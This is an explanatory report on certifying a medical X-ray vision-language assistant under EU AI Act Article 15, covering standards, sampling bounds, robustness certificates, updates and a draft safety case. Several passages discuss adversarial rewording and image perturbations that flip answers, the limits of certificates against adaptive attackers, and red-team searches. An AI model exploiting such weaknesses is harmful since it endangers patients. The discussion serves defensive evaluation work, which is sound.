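Providers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The National Law Review puts medical devices in the second group, so August 2028 is the likely date for a diagnostic X-ray assistant.

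Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. An assistant sold to private clinics in early 2028 could therefore remain exempt from Article 15 for years.

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. A provider that follows an officially accepted "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so these standards could supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. According to Nolte and colleagues, the Commission had asked for them by April 2025. But the *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, lists 4 August 2026 as the start date of its project on the robustness standard. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), was still a draft in May 2026.

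The international ISO/IEC 24029 series, on the robustness of neural networks, is further along. Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2021) is a general overview. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) provides a methodology for choosing and applying formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system. According to an ISO/IEC overview, these methods can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Part 3 covers statistical methods, and ISO/IEC lists it as a final draft awaiting approval. The published summaries of Parts 2 and 3 describe methods for assessing robustness but don't mention a pass mark.

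Medical devices also have their own approval systems, such as 510(k) clearance in the US and CE marking under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) say these processes are a poor match for models whose decisions are hard to explain or reproduce, because the processes assume that a system's behaviour can be traced and tested.

To get 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the US market. If the older device analyses X-rays without taking typed questions, the comparison doesn't measure how sensitive the new device is to wording.

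In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk requirements still apply directly to medical devices. The 2026 amendment ended direct application only for machinery, but it also lets the Commission limit individual requirements where a product's own safety law gives equivalent protection.

### Which questions and which errors count?

The rules leave the certifier to decide what evidence is sufficient. The certifier first needs to know which wordings the assistant has to handle. The hospital could provide a fixed list, a record of past questions, or a rule such as "any question that a radiologist would understand as asking about pleural effusion". A list allows proofs, and a record allows a sampling bound. A rule like this best describes what doctors need, but no method so far can check every wording that satisfies it.

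The certifier also needs a definition of harmful error, because a changed answer isn't always harmful. If the assistant wrongly reports an effusion, the doctor may look at the X-ray and correct the mistake. But if it misses a large effusion in a patient who is about to go home, the effusion may go untreated. The ratings for severity, likelihood and controllability in a hazard analysis could help doctors rank such errors before testing begins.

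Someone then has to decide which answers are correct. Radiologists can disagree about small effusions, so the reference answer might be the majority view of a panel. If the panel is wrong on 2% of X-rays, the test can't reliably confirm that the assistant is wrong on only 0.1%.

### How rare must failures be?

Suppose the certifier wants 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 effusions. If the assistant misses none, the test needs 2,995 X-rays that show an effusion. If one X-ray in ten shows an effusion, the hospital has to collect about 30,000 X-rays to get that many. If the assistant misses three, the test needs about 7,750 X-rays with effusions to support the same claim. The X-rays should come from different patients, because errors on several X-rays of one person are likely to be related.

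The 1-in-1,000 limit is a choice. At that limit, a hospital that sees 5,000 effusions a year would still expect up to five misses. One way to choose a limit is to compare the assistant with radiologists, but that requires measuring how often radiologists miss effusions under the same conditions.

A failure rate is less useful for judging safety against an attacker, who can repeat whichever input works. Nolte and colleagues note that providers can't guarantee complete protection because attackers keep adapting to defences. Rather than rely on this rate, the certifier could ask an independent team that knows how the defences work to search for successful attacks, with a stated budget and a new round after every repair.

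### Does the evidence apply to the system that doctors use?

A hospital's software usually processes an X-ray before the model receives it, and this affects what an image certificate covers. Suppose the software stretches a quarter of the file's grey levels over the whole range from black to white. This can make a difference between two files four times as large, so a certified radius of 1.2 at the model's input guarantees protection only against changes of up to 0.3 in the original file.

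This calculation assumes the software always stretches the same quarter. If it chooses the range separately for each X-ray, an attacker who changes a few pixels might shift the choice and alter the whole picture. The certifier would then also need a limit on how much that step can magnify a change.

The conversation history also matters because earlier questions and answers become part of the prompt. Suppose doctors can choose from only ten fixed questions and ask each one once. The question asked fourth could follow any of 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 sequences of earlier questions, or 4,032 if we include their yes-or-no answers. A certificate for that question on its own covers none of these. The simplest solution is to clear the history before every question, but doctors can then no longer ask follow-up questions such as "And on the left side?"

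Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component separately and then combine the results. For the X-ray assistant, these components include the software that prepares the image, the model, any judge model and the screen that shows the answer. Assessing them separately isn't enough if one component can make another's errors worse.

Li and colleagues argue that a certificate for robots would have to cover simultaneous attacks on several kinds of input. It would also have to cover whole sequences of actions, because small errors accumulate, and be fast enough for real-time use.

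### What happens after an update?

Every test result and certificate applies to one version of the model. Li and colleagues call it "safety drift" when an update accidentally changes behaviour that was previously safe. The hospital therefore needs to freeze the version it tested, or repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

Retesting a new version of an assistant can take less work than the first test, because the new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the rate at which the two versions disagree. Nirala and colleagues reused certificates between prompts in a similar way.

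Suppose the hospital has shown that the old version fails less than 1% of the time. It then asks both versions 299 new, randomly drawn questions, and they always agree. This shows that they disagree less than about 1% of the time, so the new version fails less than about 2% of the time. Each of the two test results has 95% confidence, so the combined confidence is at least 90%. Radiologists don't need to label the new X-rays, because the comparison doesn't depend on which answers are correct. But the upper bound on the failure rate grows with each update, so the hospital will eventually need to repeat the full test.

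### How much usefulness can safety cost?

An assistant that declines every question makes no wrong diagnoses, so the certifier also needs a minimum standard for usefulness. For example, the hospital might require an answer to at least 90% of suitable questions within ten seconds. At the speed Seferis and colleagues measured on four GPUs, the assistant could process roughly 250 noisy copies in that time. Even if all of them agree, the certified radius is only about 0.96 at σ = 0.5, compared with 1.23 for 1,000 copies.

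Other uses allow much less time. Li and colleagues give a limit of under 100 milliseconds for autonomous driving, where a correct decision can be unsafe if it comes too late. Smoothing LLaVA with up to 50 copies took about 1.6 seconds, about 16 times that limit.

### What each kind of evidence provides

This table compares the main kinds of evidence with these requirements. A "list certificate" covers small image changes for every wording on a fixed list:

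| Requirement | Rewording test | Worst-case search | Image certificate | List certificate | Sampling bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined wordings | Only those tested | Only failures it finds | One wording | Every wording on the list | Most questions from one source |
| Harmful errors | If doctors label the answers | If the search targets them | No, the certified answer may be wrong | No, the certified answer may be wrong | If doctors label the answers |
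| Failure rate with confidence | Only with random sampling | No | No | No | Yes |
| Adaptive attacker | No | Finds failures but can't rule them out | Yes, within the radius | Yes, within the radius and the list | No |
| Deployed system | If tested as deployed | If tested as deployed | Only if it uses the vote | Only if it uses the vote | If tested as deployed |
| After an update | Repeat | Repeat, starting with known failures | Recompute | Recompute | Repeat or compare versions |
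| Usefulness and speed | No effect on use | No effect on use | Many runs per answer | Many runs for every wording | No effect on use |

None of these methods can rule out harmful errors when an attacker is free to choose the wording.

### A short safety case for the X-ray assistant

Suppose the hospital makes this main claim: "The assistant is acceptably safe as a second reader for pleural effusion on adult chest X-rays. Doctors type their own questions and examine each X-ray before reading the answer." This claim depends on several smaller ones:

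| | Supporting claim | Possible evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital knows how its doctors ask about effusions. | A year of recorded questions, sorted by two radiologists | Obtainable |
| 2 | The limit on missed effusions is acceptable. | A hazard analysis and a comparison with radiologists | **Missing:** Article 15 sets no limit |
| 3 | In ordinary use, the assistant misses fewer than 1% of effusions. | No misses on 299 random effusions, each with a randomly drawn question | Obtainable if the assistant is accurate enough |
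| 4 | Small image changes can't alter the answer. | Certificates for the voting system that the hospital uses | **Missing:** no such results for this assistant, or for wordings outside a list |
| 5 | Images with larger alterations don't reach the assistant. | A digital signature that the scanner adds and the software checks | **Partly missing:** a signature doesn't help if someone has tampered with the scanner |
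| 6 | An attacker can't cause a harmful error by choosing the wording. | An independent search | **Missing:** a search can't prove this |
| 7 | The tests apply to the system in use. | Tests through the hospital's own software, with the history cleared | Obtainable |
| 8 | The evidence stays valid after updates. | A frozen version, or new tests after each change | Obtainable if the supplier cooperates |
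| 9 | Doctors benefit from the answers and catch dangerous errors. | A trial with doctors who use the assistant | **Missing:** none of the tests so far measures this |

Even if the hospital collects all the obtainable evidence, claim 3 allows some serious failures. Suppose one question in 200 uses a particular phrase, and the assistant misses every effusion in those questions. The overall miss rate could still be below 1%, but a doctor who always uses the phrase would get a wrong answer for every patient with an effusion. The hospital could reduce this risk by testing common phrases separately.

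Claim 5 shows why the certifier looks at the whole system. A digital signature can detect an alteration of 16 grey levels made after the scan, far beyond what the image certificates cover, without any change to the model. Nolte and colleagues similarly note that Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through backup plans and other measures outside the model.

Claim 9 is necessary because an assistant's errors can affect a doctor's judgement. A doctor who notices a small effusion might dismiss it after the assistant answers "no". Tests that run the assistant without a doctor can't measure how often this happens.

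The hospital could also narrow its main claim to an assistant with a menu of fixed questions. Claim 6 would then no longer depend on finding every dangerous wording, but the hospital would have to show that nobody can insert other text into the prompt. Ordinary security testing can help show this. Claims 2, 4 and 9 would still lack evidence.

### Are partial certificates useful or misleading?

One argument for partial certificates is that the AI Act doesn't require providers to remove every risk. A proof that covers only small image changes can still support part of a safety case, and within its radius it holds even against attacks not yet invented. The ISO/IEC overview presents formal methods as a complement to statistical testing, and claims 3 and 4 work together in this way. A failed certificate can also be useful, because if the votes on an X-ray are too close, the system can decline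 to answer and leave the decision to the doctor.

The main argument against these certificates is that people may mistake a narrow result for a general one. A buyer who sees "certified robust" is unlikely to realize that the certificate might cover only one wording and a uniform change of less than one grey level. Certificates also provide precise numbers, which could make them seem more important than the untested parts of the safety case.

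Checklists could make this worse. The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, suggests yes-or-no compliance checks, including whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider could truthfully answer "yes" after certifying 1,000 X-rays with one wording each, even if its assistant changed its answers to a third of the questions when they were reworded. A future harmonised standard would create a similar problem if it accepted image certificates as sufficient evidence of robustness, because providers could then be presumed compliant without testing any paraphrases.

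Partial certificates are worth including in a safety case, but only as evidence for the specific claim they prove. The provider should report the radius in grey levels as well as in Euclidean distance, name the wordings and system version covered, and give the share of X-rays that were not certified.
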